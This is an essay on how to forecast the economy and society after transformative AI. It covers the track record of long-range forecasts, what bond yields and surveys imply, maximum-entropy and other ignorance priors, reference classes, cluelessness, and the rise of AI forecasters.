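Choosing the right examples can make long-range forecasting look good or hopeless. Luke Muehlhauser made this complaint in a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. The proper test would be to collect many forecasts of different kinds, made by different methods, and wait at least ten years for the results.

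Old forecasts are often hard to score. Many are too vague to be judged true or false. Others are precise, but the data needed to check them may be secret, unreliable or no longer collected. Even a clear forecast that can be checked may be hard to assess. A review now published by Coefficient Giving quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. But it came without a range or a probability, so we can't tell whether an error of that size would have surprised the forecasters.

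One study avoids most of these problems because its forecasters gave probabilities from the start. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions secede.

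The main measure was the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The study compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every question the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the average scores for the 25-year forecasts:

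| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always give the true frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Forecasters without special expertise | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts on the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Nuclear experts clearly beat both rules and the other forecasters. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that acquired weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Experts on borders beat the rules but did no better than people from other fields. Tetlock and colleagues suggest the physics and engineering of building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of secession. If that is right, it supports Bostrom's view that future capabilities are easier to foresee than how people will use them.

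The evidence for the experts' skill is weaker than it appears from the table. Only three countries on the list declared themselves nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and time span as independent, but the forecasts for one country at 5, 10 and 25 years mostly succeed or fail together. The researchers also picked slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

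Their questions about nuclear war show another weakness. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance to the use of nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had been. People who correctly judge that most things will stay the same will score well in quiet decades, but a test held then can't show whether they would notice a great change coming.

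### What bond prices can reveal

Prices have an advantage over old forecasts, because investors put money on them and we can read them today. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and this pushes interest rates up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied this reasoning to AI that could either speed up growth enormously or kill everyone. In the textbook formula, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

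*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in consumption, γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Take ρ as 1% and γ as 1. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If growth jumps to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 10% risk of extinction each year, people see less point in saving and the rate is 13%.

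In an earlier version on an online forum, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. This is mainly a forecast of when the transition will come. Interest rates are a poor guide to what follows, since the prospect of abundance and the prospect of extinction both raise them.

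Low rates are evidence against a confident belief in explosive growth, but they are nearly as consistent with a 10% chance of it as with no chance. Suppose investors give a 10% chance to growth jumping from 2% to 30% in 20 years' time. With the same values of ρ and γ, the yield on a 30-year bond rises only from 3% to about 3.3%, because almost all of the bond's value comes from the other 90% of cases, in which the money will still matter to its owner. At a 50% chance, the yield would be about 5.1%.

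Other objections concern the formula. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth may give people more of what they already buy or new things to buy, and that the second kind of growth can be a reason to save. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra ten healthy years in 2050 would want to have money then. Some readers of the original argument also doubted that people who fear extinction borrow and spend as the theory predicts, since they may prefer to plan for survival.

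Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, also finds high interest rates, but for a different reason. In this model, each household's share of the new machine labour depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to own capital, even if it earns little in the meantime, and will lend only at a high rate. One-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

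Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around the time of 30 major AI model releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, tended to fall around the releases and stay lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that a crowd of forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI progress.

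*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that the estimated effects of releases in 2023 and 2024 add up to 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged around 4.25%, and calls an effect this large a puzzle.

It is also hard to say what investors were thinking. An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), concluded from a simple model that the releases had made investors expect less growth, fear extinction less, or both. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* gives a more optimistic explanation, that growth from AI would make US government debt safer. It estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if markets fully priced this in, cut yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi found in 2025 that corporate bond yields fell too, which is some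 evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because companies' borrowing costs tend to follow the government's. The fall in yields is evidence that investors react to AI, but it is consistent with all of these explanations, so it doesn't show what world they expect.

### Bets that pay too late

A contract tied directly to the later world may not give better forecasts, because its holder could gain little from being right. For example, a contract might pay $100 in 2060 if machines do nearly all work by then. Nobody would collect if the transition killed everyone or if whoever was in power ignored old contracts. If the transition brought abundance, the holder would already have nearly everything that $100 could buy.

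Such a contract can therefore be almost worthless to someone who fully expects it to pay out. Suppose a buyer gives the event a 30% chance and thinks that money would then matter a tenth as much to her as it does now. Ignoring interest, she should pay at most about $3. An observer who treated that price as a probability would put the event's chance at 3%. A contract that pays if human wages collapse could instead sell for more than its probability justifies, because it would insure its owner against a time when she would badly need the money.

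One way around this is to pay the pessimist first, while he can still use the money. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. But doubling a debt over 13 years is interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone with no fear of AI might borrow on those terms. We can therefore infer little from the bet about how likely either man thought this outcome was, and nothing about what a surviving world would be like.

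### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) reported a survey of forecasts about the later economy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, took part in the survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, forecasts came from economists, people who work on AI at companies and policy institutes, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who had ranked near the top of earlier forecasting competitions.

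The survey had separate questions on how fast AI will improve and what would follow if it does. In its "rapid" scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them. The forecasts below are for 2050 and assume that this scenario comes true. Each person gave a low estimate, with a 10% chance that the true figure would be below it, and a high estimate, with a 10% chance that it would be above it. The brackets give each group's median low and high estimates.

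| | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Adults in the labour force | Wealth held by the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent figure | 2.4% | 62.6% | 71.2% |
| Economists | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| AI experts | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 54.0% | 80.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 54.6% | 75.0% |
| General public | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 57.7% | 80.0% |

The median economist also expects labour's share of income to fall from about 55% to 45%, unemployment to be 6%, and the median household's income to rise from about $81,000 to $100,000 after inflation. Average life satisfaction would fall from 6.7 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The country would be noticeably different, but the United States has had similar growth and inequality, and a smaller labour force, at times in the past century. No group's median forecast is close to yearly growth of 30%, let alone Hanson's monthly doubling.

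The medians leave out much of the economists' uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual probabilities, they found roughly a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force. They also found that disagreements about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. The finding suggests that such disagreements would continue even if everyone agreed on what AI could do.

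The economists' growth forecast is surprisingly low for the scenario. It would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than their forecast that makes no assumption about AI. By the weak-links arithmetic, in which automating half of all work doubles output, a 25% gain corresponds to machines doing about a fifth of the work, though in the scenario they could do most of it. So the economists must expect companies to leave most of that ability unused for decades, or expect something else to cancel the gains. They give reasons of both kinds, citing slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

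The sample gives some reason for caution too. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved much sooner than 2050.

A bigger worry is that the economists' precedents all come from the industrial era. To explain why AI would spread slowly, they pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity. These comparisons are right if AI is another industrial technology, and the record supports forecasts of that kind. Keynes was right about income, and the nuclear experts were right about most countries, because the processes they knew about continued. Nobody can cite a comparably successful forecast made before the process itself changed. Economists using the same method in 1798 would have agreed with Malthus, based on the previous five centuries.

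## What probabilities to assign when little is known

Forecasters have no record of earlier intelligence explosions from which to take starting probabilities. In his reply to Szabo, Branwen recommended spreading the probabilities as evenly as the known facts allow. A good mathematical argument supports this, but it applies only after the forecaster has decided what to spread the probabilities over, and that decision largely determines the answer when the subject is the world after an intelligence explosion.

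### Equal chances and maximum entropy

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated cases as equally probable when we know of no reason to expect one more than another. The probability of an event is then the number of cases in which it happens, divided by the number of all cases. Keynes named this the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and showed how easily it leads to contradictions. If we know nothing about a book's colour, "red" and "not red" seem equally probable, so each gets 50%. The same is true of black and blue. The probabilities that the book is red, black or blue would then add up to 150%.

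Keynes therefore restricted the principle to alternatives that nobody can split into further alternatives of the same kind. "Not red" fails this test because it covers many colours, while the six faces of a die pass. A die is also physically symmetrical, which is a positive reason to expect equal chances.

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, wanted a rule that would lead any two people with the same information to the same probabilities. Edwin Jaynes was a physicist, and his rule came from the study of heat. Among all the distributions that fit what we know, we choose the one with the greatest entropy,

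*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i*. If all we have is a list of outcomes, entropy is greatest when they are equally probable, so Laplace's rule is a special case.

Suppose yearly growth after the transition can only be 2%, 10% or 42%, and a forecaster has good reason to expect an average of 10% (the figures are invented). Assigning a probability of 80% to the lowest rate and 20% to the highest fits that average, but it rules out the middle rate for no reason, and its entropy is only 0.72 bits. The maximum-entropy distribution assigns 50% to the lowest rate, 38% to the middle one and 12% to the highest, and has an entropy of 1.41 bits.

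The rule can use only what Jaynes called testable information, which is information that we can check a proposed distribution against, such as an average. His example of untestable information is that somebody called Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100. Vinge's goldfish comparison is more like the remark about Jones, because it may be relevant but nobody can say which distributions it excludes.

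### The best argument for Branwen

Branwen could have used a theorem from *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) to support his unproved claim that maximum entropy is our best guess. The paper describes a game in which a forecaster announces probabilities and an opponent, Nature, chooses the true distribution from all those that fit the known facts. The forecaster's loss is the expected penalty on the logarithmic score. Under fairly general conditions, the forecaster minimizes the worst possible loss by announcing the maximum-entropy distribution.

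With five possible constitutions and no other information, assigning each a probability of 20% minimizes a forecaster's worst-case penalty. The penalty is then the same whichever constitution turns out to be the actual one. Any other distribution gives at least one constitution less than 20%, and the penalty is larger if that one turns out to be actual.

In the growth example, too, probabilities of 50%, 38% and 12% give the same expected loss, 1.41 bits, under every distribution that averages 10%. A forecaster who gave 80% to the lowest rate and 20% to the highest, leaving none for 10%, would have an infinite loss if growth were certain to be 10%.

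Branwen is right that somebody who knows only the list of outcomes can't guarantee a smaller maximum loss than the one maximum entropy gives. This is a good reason to use maximum entropy to limit the worst possible loss, but a weaker reason to believe the resulting probabilities, because the future isn't decided by an opponent who sees our forecast and then picks the outcome that hurts us most. Grünwald and Dawid don't take a side on whether people should use the rule. They caution that worst-case methods have problems, and that maximising entropy can conflict with the ordinary way of updating probabilities on new evidence.

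Maximum entropy has been extremely successful in physics, but for a reason that doesn't apply to the world after the transition. In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that it works in physics as a shortcut for an exact calculation. If we draw a very large sample from a uniform distribution and happen to get a certain average, the sample will almost certainly look like the maximum-entropy distribution with that average. The shortcut is excellent for a jar of gas because the jar contains an enormous number of molecules, but the world after the transition would be a sample of only one.

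Jaynes wrote that the rule reliably predicts only quantities for which it produces a sharply peaked probability distribution. For many properties of a gas, the peak is about a trillionth as wide as the predicted value. When the rule assigns 20% to each of five constitutions, the distribution has no peak, so by Jaynes's standard the rule cannot reliably predict which one people will live under.

### Three answers about growth

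The theorem also assumes that the list of outcomes has already been chosen. For a quantity such as growth, a forecaster has to choose a scale before spreading probability evenly over it, and that choice can affect the forecast more than anything else.

Suppose we know only that yearly growth will be between 1% and 100%, and we want the chance that it exceeds 30%. If all growth rates are equally likely, the chance is 70/99, or 71%. If the logarithms of growth rates are equally likely instead, growth between 1% and 10% is as probable as growth between 10% and 100%, and the chance of exceeding 30% is log(100/30)/log(100), or 26%. We could also treat all doubling times as equally likely. An economy doubles in 69.7 years at 1% yearly growth, 2.64 years at 30%, and one year at 100%. Growth above 30% covers 1.64 of the 68.7 years in this range, so the chance is 2.4%.

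The economy is the same in these calculations. A growth rate and a doubling time are two ways to describe the same fact, and someone ignorant of one is equally ignorant of the other. The limits of the range matter too. The right-hand column of the table raises the upper limit from a doubling every year to Hanson's doubling every month.

| What the forecaster treats as equally likely | Chance of growth above 30%, if the economy doubles once a year at most | The same, if it doubles once a month at most |
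|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth rates | 71% | 99.99% |
| Logarithms of growth rates | 26% | 74% |
| Doubling times | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Logarithms of doubling times | 23% | 51% |

Strictly, maximum entropy has this problem only for continuous quantities. Jaynes saw that the entropy formula needs an extra ingredient there, a function *m*(*x*) that fixes which ranges of *x* count as equally wide:

*H* = −∫ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*)/*m*(*x*)] d*x*.

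But if we know only the range, the maximum-entropy distribution is *m*(*x*) itself, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. So we can't find the distribution that expresses ignorance by maximising entropy, because we have to choose *m*(*x*) first.

### Counting the ways that humans might survive

Branwen's own questions were whether there would be humans after the transition, whether there would be anything, and whether one agency would rule. These have separate possible answers, so no choice of scale arises, but a forecaster still has to decide how finely to divide them. Equal shares give the following chances that humans survive:

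| How the forecaster divides the future | Chance that humans survive |
|---|---|
| Humans; no humans | 50% |
| Humans; no humans but machines or other life; nothing at all | 33% |
| Humans or only other things, each under a singleton or many powers; nothing at all | 40% |
| Humans under one of five constitutions; no humans | 83% |
| Humans; nine different ways of dying out | 10% |

Keynes's restriction doesn't help here, because we can split every entry further. "No humans" covers many causes of extinction, and "humans" covers many ways of living. People who study disasters tend to divide the first entry more finely, and people who study constitutions the second, so the two groups could reach very different probabilities of extinction just because they divided the entries differently.

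This makes Branwen's claim ambiguous. "The maximum-entropy guess" about human survival could be 10% or 83%, and he gave no reason to prefer one list to another.

### Can symmetry fix the description?

Jaynes addressed the problem of scale by looking for changes that make no difference to what we know. Suppose two people time the same process with clocks that run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about how fast the process goes, they should assign probabilities in the same way, even though their units differ. The only kind of distribution that allows this makes the probability of a range depend solely on the ratio between its ends, so a rate between 1 and 2 is as probable as one between 10 and 20.

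If we apply this to growth that compounds continuously, the chance that yearly growth exceeds 30% is 23%. We get the same answer from doubling times, because a doubling time is 0.69 divided by the continuous growth rate. This agreement makes 23% a more defensible expression of ignorance than 71% or 2.4%.

This method works only for someone who has no idea of the time scale. We have some idea, because we know how fast the economy grows now and roughly how long it takes to build a factory. The method also needs limits on the growth rate, which have to come from elsewhere. Without limits the probabilities can't add up to 100%, and the choice of limits changes the answer, as the rise from 23% to 51% shows. The method also leaves out economies that shrink or stand still, because it applies only to growth rates above zero.

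The statistician Harold Jeffreys had found a more general rule, which gives consistent answers however we express the unknown quantity. It makes the prior probability density at a value θ proportional to √*I*(θ), where *I* measures how sharply new data would distinguish θ from nearby values. The rule requires a statistical model that gives the probability of each possible observation for each value of θ. Geneticists and physicists often have such a model, but nobody has one that connects what we can observe today with the political order after the transition.

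Even where these methods apply, they can disagree. Jaynes gives the example of a chemist who finds an unlabelled jar, takes a small sample and sees it dissolve in water. If every proportion of soluble samples between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next sample dissolves is two in three. Jeffreys's rule gives three in four. Jaynes's own analysis makes it almost certain, as a chemist would expect, since samples of one compound behave alike. Jaynes concluded that the right prior depends on exactly what we already know, and that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine one. We would face the same choice of prior if the first superintelligence left people in peace. We would have to know whether superintelligences behave alike, as samples from one jar do, before we could say how much this should reassure us about later ones.

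### Can simplicity?

Another proposal is to favour simple hypotheses. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff suggested writing each hypothesis as a computer program and giving it a weight of about 2^(−*n*), where *n* is the length of the shortest such program in bits. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to state than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

Simplicity is a reason to expect that physical laws will hold after the transition as they did before. A theory in which energy is always conserved is shorter than one in which it is conserved until the first superintelligence appears, because the exception takes extra bits to describe.

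Solomonoff's method helps much less with human survival. "There are no humans" is a short sentence, but the method uses the length of a program that would produce the whole history leading to such a world, and nobody can write one. Szabo pointed out in the comments on his post that no computer can carry out the method exactly. The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language can change every length by up to some fixed number of bits, and if that number is 100, the ratio between two weights can change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Enough data would eventually outweigh any fixed factor, but people forecasting the world after a singularity have no data from it yet.

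### Can similar cases?

Forecasters more often look for a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. Davidson (2021) did this for the date of AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. His figures are old and concern only when the transition might begin, but he spelled out each choice the method requires.

Davidson began with a rule of Laplace's for events that have never happened. After *n* failures in a row, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Researchers began trying to build AI in 1956 and had not built AGI by the end of 2020, which makes 64 failures if each year is a trial. The chance of success in 2021 is then 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%. However, the same rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year, which is absurd.

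Davidson therefore replaced the rule with one that lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/*X*, the chance after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*). He chose 1 in 300 after comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies that researchers deliberately pursued, and with technologies that changed the nature of work. After 64 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

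The answer still depends on how we divide the past into trials. With Davidson's central choices, it is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if it is a certain amount of work by researchers, and 15% if it is a certain increase in computing power. He combined several versions into a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and called the judgements behind it highly subjective. A commenter under *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, thought that the idea of a "first trial" at building AGI is too unclear to have a probability. That is too harsh for the question of timing, because we can count decades of past research.

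For the world afterwards, even the reference class is in doubt. Suppose we use Laplace's original rule to estimate the chance that humans die out:

- Humans came through both earlier speed-ups in growth, farming and industry. No extinctions in two cases gives 1/4, or 25%.
- If people have survived 50 inventions that somebody expected to end the world (an invented figure), the rule gives 1/52, or about 2%.
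- Neanderthals and Denisovans both died out after meeting modern humans. Two extinctions in two cases gives 3/4, or 75%.

We could argue about each case. For instance, many people today carry some Neanderthal DNA, and chimpanzees have survived alongside a much more capable species, though they have not fared well. The human record is also biased, because if any invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. To choose among 2%, 25% and 75%, we have to judge what superintelligence most resembles, and Hanson and Vinge began by disagreeing about much the same question.

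### Using several distributions at once

A forecaster who can't justify a single probability can report the range that seems reasonable. For the probability of growth above 30%, that range might be 2.4% to 71%. Reporting it is more honest than choosing 23% and losing track of the reason, but we then need a rule for making decisions from a range.

A hypothetical policy costs 10 units, and it saves 100 if growth exceeds 30%. If the chance of such growth is 2.4%, the policy loses 7.6 units on average, and if the chance is 71%, it gains 61. Someone who judges each option by its worst expected result will reject the policy, because doing nothing avoids the possible expected loss. A more permissive rule, called maximality, forbids an option only if some other option has a better expected result under every distribution in the set. It allows both the policy and doing nothing. If the policy cost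 only 2 units, it would do better than nothing at every probability in the range, and both rules would require it.

Evidence doesn't necessarily narrow the range. Suppose we learn something that is ten times as likely if growth will exceed 30% as if it won't. The lower figure rises from 2.4% to 20% and the upper one from 71% to 96%, so the range widens slightly. Someone who starts with every probability between 0 and 100% will still have all of them after any evidence short of proof. Sets of probabilities are therefore useful only if forecasters exclude some distributions at the start, and they need reasons to exclude them, just as they would need reasons to choose a single distribution.

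Szabo thought that stating such uncertain probabilities was false precision. He wrote that if some people guess a disaster has a 1% chance, the figure could almost as easily be 0.001% or a millionth of 1%. He added that people can invent endless disasters with an average probability of practically zero, so anyone who asks for money to prevent one has to show why it deserves attention. That demand is fair, but uncertainty about a probability doesn't make it negligible. If 1%, 0.001% and a millionth of 1% are equally plausible, their average is about a third of 1%, almost all of which comes from the 1% figure.

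### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Every set of probabilities discussed so far covers a list of outcomes, and the true outcome may not be on the list. In 1862 the physicist later known as Lord Kelvin wrote that the Sun had almost certainly not lit the Earth for 500 million years, unless there were sources of heat that nobody yet knew about. He gave that possibility very little weight, but there was such a source, nuclear fusion, and the Sun is about 4.6 billion years old.

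In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss how to reason when some possibilities are unknown. Adding a catch-all such as "none of these" is easier than deciding how to adjust the probabilities when one of the possibilities it covers comes to light. One proposal is to reduce the probabilities of the other possibilities by the same proportion. Suppose a forecaster gives human survival 60% and extinction 40%, then realises that people might merge with machines so gradually that neither description fits. If the new possibility gets 20%, survival falls to 48% and extinction to 32%, so survival remains one and a half times as likely as extinction.

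Steele and Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility should often change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two of them are having an affair. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This possibility, which you had never considered, should make an affair much less likely compared with an innocent friendship, because it explains the lie. A new idea about the singularity could likewise undermine the main argument for one outcome without affecting the arguments for the others.

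Nobody knows how large the catch-all should be. In 1953 I. J. Good, who later forecast the intelligence explosion, published a method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 15 of them belong to species that turned up only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 15%. If we had a list of 20 great social changes, and 12 were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next would be of a new kind would be about 60%. But historians don't agree on what counts as a kind of social change the way biologists largely agree on what counts as a species of butterfly, and anyone who divides the changes finely enough can make every one unique. The method does at least show that a catch-all of 1% or 2% would be hard to defend for anything that depends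 on social institutions.

### Choosing an action without knowing its effects

If our probabilities are this arbitrary, it may be impossible to say which actions will do more good in the long run. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In 2000 James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who kills everyone in a village except one pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. Two thousand years later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Lenman concluded that if the rightness of an action depends on all its consequences, we almost never know whether we have acted rightly. The problem also affects other moral theories because, as Greaves points out, any plausible theory has to give some weight to consequences.

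In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) accepts that the largest effects of an action are often unforeseeable, but argues that in simple cases this shouldn't affect our choice. Helping someone across a road might eventually cause the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping, and we have no reason to think one more likely. If the distant effect is equally likely to be a gain or a loss of a million units, its expected value is zero, so the small benefit to the person crossing the road determines the choice.

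This argument uses the principle of indifference, but in a fairly safe way. It pairs each story in which helping leads to disaster with an equally plausible story in which not helping does. This doesn't require a complete list of distant effects, and dividing the stories more finely leaves the pairs intact. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves allows.

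In complex cases the symmetry breaks down, because we have specific reasons to expect large distant effects in both directions and don't know how to weigh them. Giving bed nets to prevent malaria saves children's lives, but it may also change the size of the population, with further effects that could be good or bad. Similarly, delaying the first superintelligence might give researchers time to make it safe or give a less careful group time to build it first.

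Tiny differences in probability then matter a great deal. If a distant effect will be either a gain or a loss of a million units, and the chance of a gain is 50.1% instead of 50%, its expected value is 2,000 units instead of zero. If we know only that the chance lies between 49% and 51%, the expected value could be anything from −20,000 to +20,000, and we can't choose on the basis of a foreseeable benefit of 100 units.

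The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that if our set of reasonable probabilities is wide and maximality is the right rule for choosing, we may not be required to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants wishes to sick children, even if we care only about doing the most good. Each charity does better under some reasonable probability distribution over the distant effects. For the transition, maximality would permit nearly every seriously proposed policy, because each has some reasonable argument that it would help.

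A commenter under *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum discussion of Mogensen's paper, replied that similar arguments apply to decisions about one's own interests, yet nobody takes them as a reason to wander blindly into the road. The comparison shows that we can sometimes choose sensibly despite unforeseeable effects. But being hit by a car is far worse for you than almost anything unforeseeable that might follow from waiting to cross. When we care about everyone who will ever live, the unforeseeable effects may matter more than the foreseeable ones.

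If we have no specific reason to expect an action's distant effects to be mostly good or mostly bad, we can ignore them and act on the effects we can foresee. If we have reasons on both sides, we can still choose an option that does better than the others under every reasonable probability distribution, if there is one. If there isn't, the probabilities don't determine what to do, and anyone who claims they do has usually chosen one distribution without saying so.

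### Where to start on particular questions

People can reasonably begin from different kinds of prior for different features of the later world, because they know different amounts about each.

The claim that physical limits will still hold deserves a probability close to 1. It is simpler to suppose that the laws behind them stay the same than that they change, and experiments have tested many of these laws very precisely. A limit based on a list of known methods, as Kelvin's was, deserves a lower probability, since somebody may find another method.

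The best ignorance prior for growth spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the continuous growth rate, but a forecaster should first set aside some probability for an economy that shrinks, stands still or no longer exists. If that share is 25%, and the rest covers growth from 1% a year upwards, the chance of growth above 30% a year is 17% if the upper limit is a doubling every year and 39% if it is a doubling every month. These figures are a starting point for someone who has not looked at any economic model. A reader who finds the weak-links argument convincing should lower the estimate, and one who expects machines to do all bottleneck work soon should raise it.

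We have no symmetry or long record from which to estimate who will hold power. The world has never had a singleton, but superintelligence could remove the obstacles to one, such as slow communication and soldiers who might mutiny. It is safer to try a wide range of probabilities for a singleton, such as 20% to 80%, and see which forecasts change little. With the odds assumed earlier for each kind of world, the chance of rapid expansion into space stays between 67% and 88%, but the chance that one particular value comes to rule everything varies fourfold, from 6% to 24%.

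Counting outcomes is worthless for estimating the chance of human survival, and the reference classes give a risk of extinction anywhere from 2% to 75%. Even such a wide range can settle some decisions. A precaution that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth taking at every probability in the range if it meant giving up less than 0.2% of what people would lose by dying out. If it meant giving up 5%, it would be worth taking only if the risk were above 50%. To find out whether the risk is that high, people would need evidence about what goals the machines will have and who will control them.

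## Whether deliberate action can make the outcome more predictable

Branwen told Szabo that to beat a maximum-entropy guess about the world after a singularity, people have to intervene to make their prediction more likely to come true. In a similar way, someone who has bought the ingredients for soup and does all the cooking at home can be nearly certain of having soup tonight without knowing how appetite works.

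In the earlier example, a forecaster who gives each of five possible political orders a 20% chance loses 2.32 bits. If people work to bring about one of the five and raise its chance to 60%, leaving 10% for each of the others, a forecaster who knows this expects to lose only 1.77 bits. The expected loss falls because the outcome is less uncertain, not because anyone has become better at forecasting.

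Branwen's claim assumes that people can foresee some effects of their actions. If they couldn't foresee any, they couldn't deliberately make an outcome more likely, which is why Bostrom thought total unpredictability would make trying to steer the future pointless. Szabo liked the saying that we don't predict the future but make it, yet he doubted that any organisation could make a significant positive difference to something so uncertain. They disagree about how much people must be able to predict before they can usefully intervene.

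### Better forecasters

People can also reduce their ignorance by forecasting better, and machines have recently become good at this. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Questions included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The forecasts covered only about four months, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

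Metaculus, the company behind the cup, also compares AIs with professional forecasters it selects. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AIs could overtake these professionals by mid-2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that AIs have already nearly caught up. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July on its own questions. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but had written a year earlier that AIs couldn't compete with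 the best human forecasters.

Most of these questions are about what will happen, but people who want to steer events need to know what would happen if they took a particular action. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions.

A good conditional forecast can still mislead people about whether an action helps. For example, disaster may be very likely in cases where governments slow AI down, even if slowing it down helps, because they will mostly do so when AI already looks dangerous. Astral Codex Ten describes a possible remedy, which is to forecast every combination of the relevant facts and compare cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but not for a machine. The institute's researchers are testing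 AIs on Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with the transition.

AI is also unusually hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis.

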